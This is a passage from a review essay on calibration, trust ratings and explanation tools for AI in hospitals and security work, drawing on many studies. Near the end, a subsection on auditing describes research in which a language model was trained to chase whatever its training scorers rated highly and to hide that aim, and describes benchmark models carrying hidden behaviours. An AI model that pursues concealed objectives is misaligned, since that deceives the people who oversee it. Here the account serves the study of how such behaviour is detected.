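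Stated confidence made people believe the predictions more but did not lead them to follow the model more or give it a higher overall rating. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have used the displayed confidence as a starting point when estimating the chance that a prediction was right. People may also follow a prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold. If a physician follows any reading she thinks is at least 60% likely to be right, raising her estimate from 70% to 77% will not change whether she follows it.

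Even so, people do sometimes take confidence into account. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people followed the model more when its confidence was high, and confidence varied widely from case to case. Rechkemmer and Yin instead showed each group confidence scores from a narrow range, along with accuracy figures that people may have taken more seriously.

The choice of question therefore matters, because an evaluator who asked people how likely each prediction was to be right would have wrongly expected them to follow the more confident models more often. The overall trust rating matched the direction of all three figures, but people gave it after the last case, so it was not a forecast. The comparison also uses group averages, so it doesn't show whether the most trusting individuals switched most. The participants were laypeople with little at stake. Behaviour can also change when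 ratings don't, as it did in the experiments of Li and colleagues (before they added a warning) and Nizri and colleagues.

### Do researchers measure trust and reliance separately?

Benk and Sokol claim that researchers measure trust calibration, their term for trust alignment, in largely the same way as appropriate reliance. They say experimenters typically make an AI more or less trustworthy and then count how often people follow it. They cite several studies but don't count how many work this way.

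Other research partly supports the claim that the field largely treats trust and behaviour as interchangeable. Rechkemmer and Yin call all four of their measures "trust", although two of them record behaviour (how often people agreed with the model and how often they switched to its answer). Patton names five more works that do the same. But Wischnewski and colleagues found many trust questionnaires in their survey of 96 studies, and Fike and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed often measured trust as an attitude. The criticism is fair for a substantial number of studies, but "largely" is too strong for the field as a whole.

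Trust ratings and behaviour measure different things, even when researchers give them the same name. Raising the model's confidence changed people's beliefs by 0.56 standard deviations but their switching by 0.04. Patton included only articles that measured subjective trust and behaviour separately, so the correlation of 0.15 is more informative than a higher one from studies that used the same count for both.

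Benk and Sokol also point out that deciding whether to trust an AI is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. A physician who doubts a reading can order a CT scan, ask a colleague or re-examine the patient later. Trust might affect how closely she checks the tool more than whether she finally agrees with it. Patton reports that people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only 41 people and leaves out a study with the opposite result, in which people could click to see more information. With that study included, the average is −0.14, or about −0.04 if larger studies count for more.

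### After an error and at higher stakes

A hospital most needs to know how physicians behave after the tool has made a mistake, or when a mistake would do serious harm. Fike and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys on AI advice under risk or conflicting information, and selected six for close reading. Four did not measure reliance directly, and only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Trust ratings in that experiment fell modestly after the errors and reliance fell even less, so people kept following wrong advice.

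If this pattern is common, a hospital that surveyed its physicians after a run of bad readings could be falsely reassured. It would find that trust had fallen and might assume that physicians were checking the tool more carefully. But a single experiment can't establish how common the pattern is. Fike and colleagues did not intend their review to be comprehensive, and they excluded studies that dealt only with clinical workflow. Some experiments outside their review do track behaviour after errors. Li and Steyvers gave people feedback on each of 50 trials and saw them learn from it, but the task was judging coloured dots, and nothing serious depended on the results.

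### What ratings are good for

Defenders of ratings can reply that a questionnaire costs little and that a hospital can repeat it every month. A low correlation across people also doesn't rule out a close relation within each person. Suppose that after an update, one physician's trust falls from 70 to 50 out of 100, and the share of disagreements in which she follows the tool falls from 60% to 40%. Her colleague's trust falls from 40 to 20, and his share falls from 80% to 60%. The more trusting physician follows the tool less both before and after the update, yet each physician's trust and reliance fall together by 20 points. A hospital that tracked changes in each person's ratings would learn something it would miss by comparing people. The finding that ratings rise faster than reliance suggests that the relation will seldom be this neat.

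Ratings may also be better at forecasting whether people adopt a tool than whether they follow a particular reading, because adoption is a decision about the whole tool and most questionnaires cover the whole tool. Fike and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Choudhury and Shamszare in which trust strongly predicted adoption and continued use. That study relied on people's perceptions, and people who report both their trust and their use may make the two answers consistent. A stronger test would compare ratings with login records, including those of people who later abandoned the tool. Even a good forecast of adoption would not show that people used the tool safely.

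Patton also argues for measuring trust because it affects how the work feels. An operator who must use a tool she distrusts may feel more stress and have less time for other tasks because she is watching it. A low rating could reveal this problem even if she follows the tool as often as other operators do.

### What a valid test would look like

To test whether trust ratings predict behaviour, researchers should first ask operators to estimate, as percentages, how often the tool is right on particular kinds of case and how often they are right themselves. Some days later, the operators would work through new cases at a normal pace, with some busy periods and real consequences for mistakes. The researchers would record each operator's answers before and after she sees the tool's reading, and any checks she makes, then observe her again after she learns of an error.

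A test of whether trust ratings predict what operators do would need about 350 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Each operator must also see enough errors to measure how often they follow wrong readings. Suppose this rate averages 50% across operators, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each operator sees 10 errors, chance would produce about half of the measured variation between them. With 40 errors each, it would produce about a fifth, but if the tool errs on 5% of cases, each operator would have to see about 800 cases to encounter 40 errors.

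The researchers should also check whether the ratings improve a forecast based on the tool's accuracy and the hospital's logs, which may record how often each physician switched to the tool's answer last month. That past behaviour could easily predict future behaviour better than the ratings do. Trust ratings would be worth collecting for this purpose only if they improved the forecast.

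## Do test scores hold for new cases and for language models?

A hospital computes a tool's calibration error from past cases, but physicians use the tool on new ones. Even a good score may be a poor guide to how the tool will perform on the next patient, who may belong to a group on which it does badly or may have been X-rayed on a machine that was not part of the test.

### Errors that cancel out

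Suppose a chest-scan tool displays a 30% chance of pneumothorax for each of 200 patients. Half have emphysema, a lung disease that can leave large air pockets, which may look like a pneumothorax on an X-ray.

| Patients scored 30% | Number | Have a pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| With emphysema | 100 | 10 |
| Without emphysema | 100 | 50 |
| All | 200 | 60 |

The tool is calibrated at this score of 30%, because 60 of the 200 patients have a pneumothorax. But the score is 20 points too high for patients with emphysema and 20 points too low for the others. A physician who orders a CT whenever the score is above 20% will scan all the emphysema patients, although their real chance of a pneumothorax is only 10%. A physician with a threshold of 40% will scan nobody, although half of the patients without emphysema have a pneumothorax.

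The maker can fix this by calibrating the tool within each group, which means measuring how common the condition is in each and correcting the display to 10% and 50%. An evaluator can also report a separate expected calibration error (ECE) for each group. Before the correction, it is 0.20 for both groups here, although the overall ECE is 0. Each group then needs hundreds of confirmed cases, because the ECE is unreliable in small samples. Someone also has to identify the right groups, since a tool can be calibrated for women and for patients over 70 but not for women over 70.

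ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, found opposite errors of this kind in a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was severely overconfident on questions about moving objects and about the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been at the scene. No single correction, up or down, would fix both.

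An average can also hide rare mistakes made with high confidence. If a tool displays 99% confidence on 1,000 scans and misreads 30 of them, it errs three times as often as that confidence implies, yet its ECE is only 0.02. A tool that displays 60% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 but may do less harm, because physicians are more likely to check a reading marked 60% than one marked 99%. Evaluators should therefore separately report the error rate among the most confident readings.

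### When the cases change

A tool that is calibrated only on average can fail when the mix of patients changes. If a lung clinic installs the tool from the example, and 80% of its patients who score 30% have emphysema, only 18% of all its patients with that score will have a pneumothorax. Calibrating the tool separately for patients with and without emphysema would prevent this error, but it would not help if the images changed, for instance because a new X-ray machine produced blurrier ones.

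*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether calibration holds when the data change. The researchers trained networks to classify photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling, the one-constant correction that had worked well for Guo and colleagues, kept the ECE low on mildly distorted photographs, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. Engineers choose the constant using clean photographs, so it does not adjust when distortion lowers accuracy.

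Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. But even a method that works on blurred images may fail on a wholly unfamiliar input. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on images that were not digits. Most methods still produced highly confident answers.

Current language models have a similar weakness. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage before and after answering. The questions were an English trivia set, its Marathi translation, and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events in the Marathi news. The table gives the ECE for each.

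| | English trivia | Translated trivia | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation had little effect on GPT-5.4 and a modest effect on Claude, but both models were much worse calibrated on the local questions. Their confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for the confidence Claude gave after answering fell from 0.70 on the English trivia to 0.62 on the local questions. Kale warns that the local questions differed from the trivia in other ways too, so local content may not be the only cause. The size of the change matters more to a buyer than its cause. One model's ECE rose from 0.08 on a public test to 0.26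 on questions closer to what a Marathi newsroom might ask.

### Three signals of a language model's confidence

A chest-scan tool usually has one score per finding, but evaluators can obtain a language model's confidence in several ways.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word fragment, or token. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a longer answer, the evaluator can use the probability of the whole answer, often corrected for length.
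- **Confidence stated in words.** The evaluator asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident".
- **Agreement.** The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If seven answers out of ten name the same city, the agreement is 70%.

These signals can differ widely for the same answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement across ten answers and, instead of token probabilities, a probe. Their probe was a small classifier that read a model's internal activity before the model began its answer. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, and published their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

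They had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but agreement, stated confidence and the probe all had nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. These pooled figures cover different sets of questions, with about twice as many for agreement and the probe as for stated confidence, so a fairer comparison uses the 842 questions for which all three signals were available.

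| Signal | ECE, all available questions | ECE, same 842 questions | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the same questions, agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. The models were right on 28% of these questions, so a program that always displayed 28% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.202. After the researchers recalibrated stated confidence, it behaved rather like that program, staying close to the average accuracy and, in most of the tests, never rising above 50%. A buyer who compared only the ECEs would choose the signal that is worst at picking out errors.

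The recalibration also hides how poor the original statements were. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of cases. The researchers then let the models answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. Their numerical ratings also had a correlation of only 0.13 with their confidence on a five-grade verbal scale.

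The results come from small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may state their confidence more consistently. Measuring agreement also takes about ten times as much computation, which matters for a security team with thousands of alerts a day.

### How good is the confidence of current models?

The best evidence in favour of current models comes from ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026), which gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would score 0.1875.

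The Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, so the leading models did well partly, but not only, because they answered more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. A model with that accuracy that reported 82.7% confidence on every question would score 0.143. Gemini's score was better than that, so its confidence must have separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

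Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting confidence equal to their chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with a score of 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a buyer can't assume that a cheaper version of a well-calibrated model is also well calibrated.

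The evidence is much less favourable for smaller reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available models of this kind on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. The models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603, which is not far above chance.

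The researchers also trained more than ten other methods to estimate whether an answer was right, and tested them on question sets not used in training. They report a trade-off between calibration and discrimination because no method was best at both, but the trade-off almost disappears among the leading methods. A classifier that used the model's written reasoning had the best AUROC, 0.672, with an ECE of 0.160. A version that also used the way the reasoning was divided into steps had the best ECE, 0.148, with an AUROC of 0.670. More importantly, even the best method was poor at finding errors. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly every method was badly miscalibrated.

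The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in their questions as well as their models. A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and another quarter were calculations that most of the models found easy. A model can score well by being confident about the calculations and unsure about the unknowable questions. It is harder to tell which of two similar medical answers is wrong. In Kale's test, which used large commercial models and kept each kind of question separate, the AUROC after answering ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. An operator with a narrow task needs to find errors within one kind of question, and current models' stated confidence is therefore less useful for that than for separating easy kinds of question from impossible ones.

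*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weak discrimination. The three small reasoning models it examined stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers and penalizing the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. But this training can reinforce only the numbers a model already produces, so it rarely reinforces low ones. In one experiment, the ECE fell during training while the AUROC did not improve, because the model only moved between a few high values. When the trained model went from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

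To fix this, they first train the model on equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence, so that it learns to use the full range. They report that this improved calibration and discrimination with five training methods. So the weakness may come partly from how developers train these models and need not be permanent.

A model's confidence may reflect its own abilities or only how hard a question looks. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks before they tried it. They then looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no. If models could judge their own abilities, the one that said yes should usually have done better.

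The difference in confidence between two models was barely correlated with the difference in their performance, with an average correlation of 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.07 on one set of mathematics problems. Among models of similar accuracy the correlation disappeared, except in mathematics, where some reasoning models had solved the problem before reporting whether they could. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models was a better predictor of whether a model would be right than that model's own repeated judgments. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with the average judgment and 0.63 with its own.

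An operator can still benefit from a warning that a question is hard for language models in general, but she can't expect one about weaknesses specific to the model she uses. The study tested only yes-or-no judgments, most of them made before answering, so it may underestimate how informative the confidence an operator sees after the answer is. In Kale's experiment, confidence stated after the answer had a higher AUROC than confidence stated before it in five of six comparisons.

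Buyers will seldom find calibration results in a maker's own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

### What readers infer from the prose

People who read a language model's answer usually can't see its token probabilities, so they have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far these judgments differ from the model's internal confidence. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with the models' default explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right.

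The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, was moderately good at identifying errors, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers' estimates for the same models had an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60, so most of the information in the models' confidence did not reach readers. Readers' estimates were also much worse calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated how reliable the answers were.

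In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in a long version, a short version or with no reasons. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. A maker could therefore raise operators' confidence in a tool by making its reports longer.

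Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where it already did, for example where "I am not sure" came with low internal confidence. Readers' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subject, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. A physician would benefit more from recognising a doubtful answer if they could order another test.

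The models are several generations old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. But the effect of length depends on how readers respond, so it should persist with newer models.

### What to score and how often

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to state which signal they tested, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. The evaluator of an interpretive tool should score the signal the operator sees. If the screen shows a percentage, the evaluator should score that percentage and give the model the same instructions the product uses. If the screen shows only prose, the evaluator has to ask operators what probability they infer from it and score their answers. A maker who finds that agreement works better than stated confidence can display agreement, and should then test that display.

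A hospital should re-estimate a score after any change that could affect it, such as a new model version, new instructions to the model, a different scanner or a new group of patients. Between such changes, the number of confirmed cases limits how often a new estimate is worth making. Suppose readings marked 80% used to be right 80% of the time and are now right only 70% of the time. The hospital needs about 140 confirmed readings at that level for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it confirms ten a week, that takes 14 weeks, and a monthly estimate would mostly reflect chance. Detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 3% among the most confident readings would take about 400 confirmed readings at that level. The hospital should randomly select which readings to confirm, because the ones physicians already doubt are not typical.

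A hospital can track the average confidence a tool displays each day without knowing any correct answers, and a sudden change is a reason to investigate. However, a steady average is only weak evidence that the tool is still accurate, because confidence can stay high while accuracy falls, as it did on the harder mathematics problems.

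## Tools that explain or inspect another model

Calibration and the other scores are harder to compute for a tool that explains another model, because there is seldom a record of why that model produced its output. Suppose a classifier gives a network connection an 80% chance of being an attack, and a SHAP chart attributes 15 of those percentage points to an unusual port (the connection's numbered channel). An engineer could collect a thousand such charts and still not know how many were right.

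It is also unclear what would make the chart right. It could describe how the classifier would respond to a different port, what happens inside the classifier, or whether an unusual port is a good reason to suspect an attack. An explanation can be true in one of these senses and false in another. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises a seminar at which Peter Clark defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Another speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Two tools that did well in published evaluations may therefore have been tested for quite different properties.

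### Substitutes for the right answer

Researchers can test an explanation tool by planting a feature for it to find. They might train a chest-scan model on X-rays in which every pneumothorax case has a small mark in the corner, confirm that erasing the mark changes the model's readings, and then see whether the tool highlights it. If they repeat this with many models, including some trained without a mark, they can count the tool's hits and false alarms and check whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. However, planted features tend to be simpler and stronger than the ones a model learns by itself, so a tool that finds every mark may still miss subtler problems.

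Another substitute is to test whether an explanation predicts the model's response to changed inputs. In a deletion test, the evaluator blurs an image bit by bit, starting with the pixels the explanation ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the model's confidence should fall quickly. But confidence may fall because the blurred image is unlike anything in the training data, not because an important feature is missing. A tool could also forecast with 90% confidence that removing a certain feature will reverse a reading. An evaluator could then check 200 such forecasts and compute an expected calibration error (ECE).

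The easiest check is to produce the explanation again. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation stable if it hardly changes when the method is rerun on the same model with different random numbers, and robust if it hardly changes when the model is also refit on newly drawn data. If the unusual port ranks first in one run and fifth in the next, at least one of the rankings is wrong. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because a tool that attributed every alert to the port would be perfectly stable.

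A model's confidence is a poor guide to the stability of its explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) examined counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. On all ten data sets, and with almost every method of estimating uncertainty, these explanations were more stable where noise in the data made the model more uncertain. An operator who ignored counterfactuals whenever the model's confidence was low would often discard the more stable ones.

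### Putting an interval on an explanation

Some tools attach a margin of error to each feature's importance. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) describes one of them, CXPlain, which trains a second model to estimate each feature's importance and repeats the training on resampled data to see how much the estimates vary. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues instead built Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP. Their version of LIME, BayesLIME, would explain the alert as follows.

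1. Make 100 altered copies of the connection, keeping or replacing each feature at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of an attack.
3. Fit a formula that adds a fixed contribution for each feature to a constant, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The contributions are the explanation.
4. Compute a 95% credible interval for each contribution from the number of copies and the size of the formula's errors.

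If the method keeps each feature about half the time, the interval extends in each direction by roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(4*s*² / (*w* × *N*)),

where *N* is the number of copies, *w* is their average weight and *s*² is the formula's average squared error. Suppose every copy has a weight of 1 and *s* is 0.2, so the formula typically misses the classifier's output by 20 percentage points. With 100 copies the margin is 0.08. If the port contributes 0.15 and the time of day 0.10, their intervals run from 0.07 to 0.23 and from 0.02 to 0.18, so the engineer can't tell which matters more. With 2,000 copies the margin falls below 0.02, which would separate them if the estimates stayed the same. She can also turn the formula round to find that a margin of 0.02 takes about 1,540 copies.

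Slack and colleagues show why this is useful with a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. For one defendant, ordinary LIME's explanation from 100 copies contradicted its explanation from 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 copies, which showed that it was still uncertain which feature was most important.

They also tested the intervals by computing 95% intervals from 100 copies and counting how often these contained the values they got from 10,000 copies. Across 13 groups of cases, the share was 91% to 97% for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for the Bayesian version of SHAP. The intervals are therefore fairly well calibrated, but only as forecasts of what the same method would produce with many more copies.

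BayesLIME's intervals don't account for the possibility that the formula is too simple. Suppose a classifier flags a connection whenever exactly one of two features is present. Adding either feature then raises the score half the time and lowers it the other half. With 10,000 equally weighted copies, BayesLIME would give each feature a contribution of about 0, with a margin of 0.02, although the two features completely determine the output. BayesLIME also reports how badly the formula fits, and that figure would be large here. But an engineer who looked only at the intervals would conclude that neither feature matters.

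The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about how the method alters its copies. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a model designed to deceive LIME would probably deceive BayesLIME too. A narrow interval also doesn't indicate whether the connection was an attack.

Slack and colleagues also ran a small user study. They hid the parts of handwritten digits that each method ranked as most important and asked 31 people to name the digits. The error rate was 30.7% when BayesLIME chose the parts to hide and 25.7% when LIME did. This shows that BayesLIME found parts that people need to recognise a digit, which may not be the parts the model uses.

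Löfström and colleagues describe and then speed up an earlier method, Calibrated Explanations. It covers a different source of uncertainty, the limited number of cases available to calibrate the model. Using an archive of alerts whose true cause is known, it calibrates the classifier's score for the new connection twice, once counting the connection as harmless and once as an attack. If the results are 78% and 84%, it combines them into an estimate of 79%. It then alters one feature at a time and recalculates. If altering the port lowers the estimate to 60%, with a range from 55% to 66%, the port's weight is 79 − 60 = 19 points, with a range from 13 to 24.

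This explanation starts from a calibrated probability, so it doesn't inherit the classifier's overconfidence. But the port's range leaves out some uncertainty, because the method subtracts from a fixed 79% when that estimate has its own range. The method guarantees that one of the two probabilities for the connection is calibrated, but this guarantee applies only to the prediction, not to the weight of any feature.

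### Calibrating a model changes its explanations

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, found that correcting a model's confidence can change its explanations even when its answers stay the same. They calibrated several image classifiers after training and compared the saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, before and after. For one network, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to 0.04. The maps changed noticeably with all four explanation methods, and most with the two that use only the model's output scores.

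For example, suppose an overconfident two-class model gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Hiding one patch of the image lowers this to 99%, and hiding another lowers it to 95%, so the second patch looks more than five times as important as the first. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 changes the three figures to about 97%, 91% and 81%. The second patch now looks about two and a half times as important, although the network and its answer are the same.

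Scafarto and colleagues also used deletion tests to see whether the new maps were better. For the two methods that use only output scores, blurring the highest-ranked pixels lowered confidence faster with the new maps than with the old ones. The other two methods hardly improved. Comparing a model before and after calibration is delicate because calibration changes the confidence that the test measures. The researchers therefore scaled each confidence curve to start at 1. They found that blurring randomly chosen pixels gave similar curves before and after calibration, which suggests that the comparison was fair. The results probably overstate how much calibration matters to explanations in general, because the researchers left out three popular methods that calibration had hardly affected in early trials.

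If operators will use the calibrated version of a model, buyers should evaluate explanations on that version. An update meant only to correct the displayed confidence could also change which areas of a scan the tool highlights.

### What people do with explanations

Specialist training doesn't stop people from accepting explanations too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists look for such problems using SHAP or InterpretML, a package of models whose predictions are sums of separate contributions. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. People who misunderstand a chart can't judge how often it is right, so their trust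 is unlikely to depend on how reliable the tool is.

Visual summaries of a model's uncertainty may be no better than plain accuracy figures. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed 100 people visual summaries of two models that recognise handwritten digits. Each summary mapped the whole data set, with uncertain cases in a different shade, and gave examples of digits classified with high or low certainty. Both models had the same stated accuracy, but people trusted the better one more, by 0.6 points on a six-point scale (an effect of about half a standard deviation). Another 96 people saw only accuracy figures for a different pair of models. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the explanations or how much they trusted them.

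The better model had fewer uncertain cases, and they were the right ones, the badly written digits. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 relied on the number of uncertain cases and 29 on whether the examples made sense. Counting uncertain cases gave the right answer here, but it would favour an overconfident model over one that reports its uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show that the pictures helped people recognise when a model was uncertain about the right cases.

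Telling people about a model's weaknesses in advance has also had little effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to assess 15 readings from a tool that looks for skin cancer. Each reading came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Before starting, some participants saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident readings, unconfident readings or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the tool's output.

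This last group was the only one whose ratings of individual readings differed reliably in alignment from those of people who had seen no examples, and the difference appeared on only some of the six benchmarks, such as accuracy and recall. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably. Alignment did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which readings were right. In the dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, people who got feedback after every trial did learn.

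Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the set of cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual readings and the benchmarks, while the introduction added about 3%. But most of the benchmarks differed from set to set, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings. The study also measured people's ratings, not whether they relied on the readings, and people hardly distinguished between trusting a reading and thinking it accurate.

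The most encouraging evidence comes from explanations that people can check. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

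Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players also didn't always respond to the most informative features of an explanation. A language model's rating of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right. Players' choices were more closely related to surface features such as quotations. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices.

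These explanations were arguments about the quiz answer and did not describe how the AI had reached it. A player can check a cited clue against the question in seconds, but an engineer has nothing so readily available to check a SHAP chart against. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the explanation was a chart of this kind, and it did not improve people's accuracy.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

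Researchers have recently run more ambitious tests with planted answers on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its planted objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others also had access to its internal workings and training data. This shows that people with enough access can find a planted objective, but not how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

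*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, compares tools more systematically. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The researchers measured how often an AI agent identified the behaviour with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent. It did best with tools that only query the model from outside, although some that read the model's internal activity were also useful. This is direct evidence that a tool's score when tested alone can poorly predict how well an investigator does with it, at least when the investigator is an AI.

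Neither study reports how well any tool's stated confidence matched its accuracy, or how often auditors accepted a false lead. Four teams with one model each could not have provided a meaningful estimate of either. To measure them, researchers would have to give human auditors many models, including some with nothing planted, and record every lead a tool produced, the tool's stated confidence in it and whether the auditor pursued it. The models without a planted behaviour are essential because an auditor who knows something is hidden has good reason to follow even weak leads, whereas an engineer checking an ordinary model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

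## Evidence from clinicians

No study appears to show that a calibration, uncertainty or trust score measured beforehand predicts how safely clinicians act when a tool is wrong. Several experiments record how clinicians respond to wrong readings, but most test a single tool, which has only one calibration score, and few relate clinicians' behaviour to an earlier trust rating. The closest study relates a score for each radiologist to how much AI helped them, but it does not separately analyse the cases the AI got wrong.

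Many of these experiments used simulated tools or models that are now several years old. Current tools make different mistakes, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians respond to wrong advice than of how often hospitals should expect it.

### Wrong readings of scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

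| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

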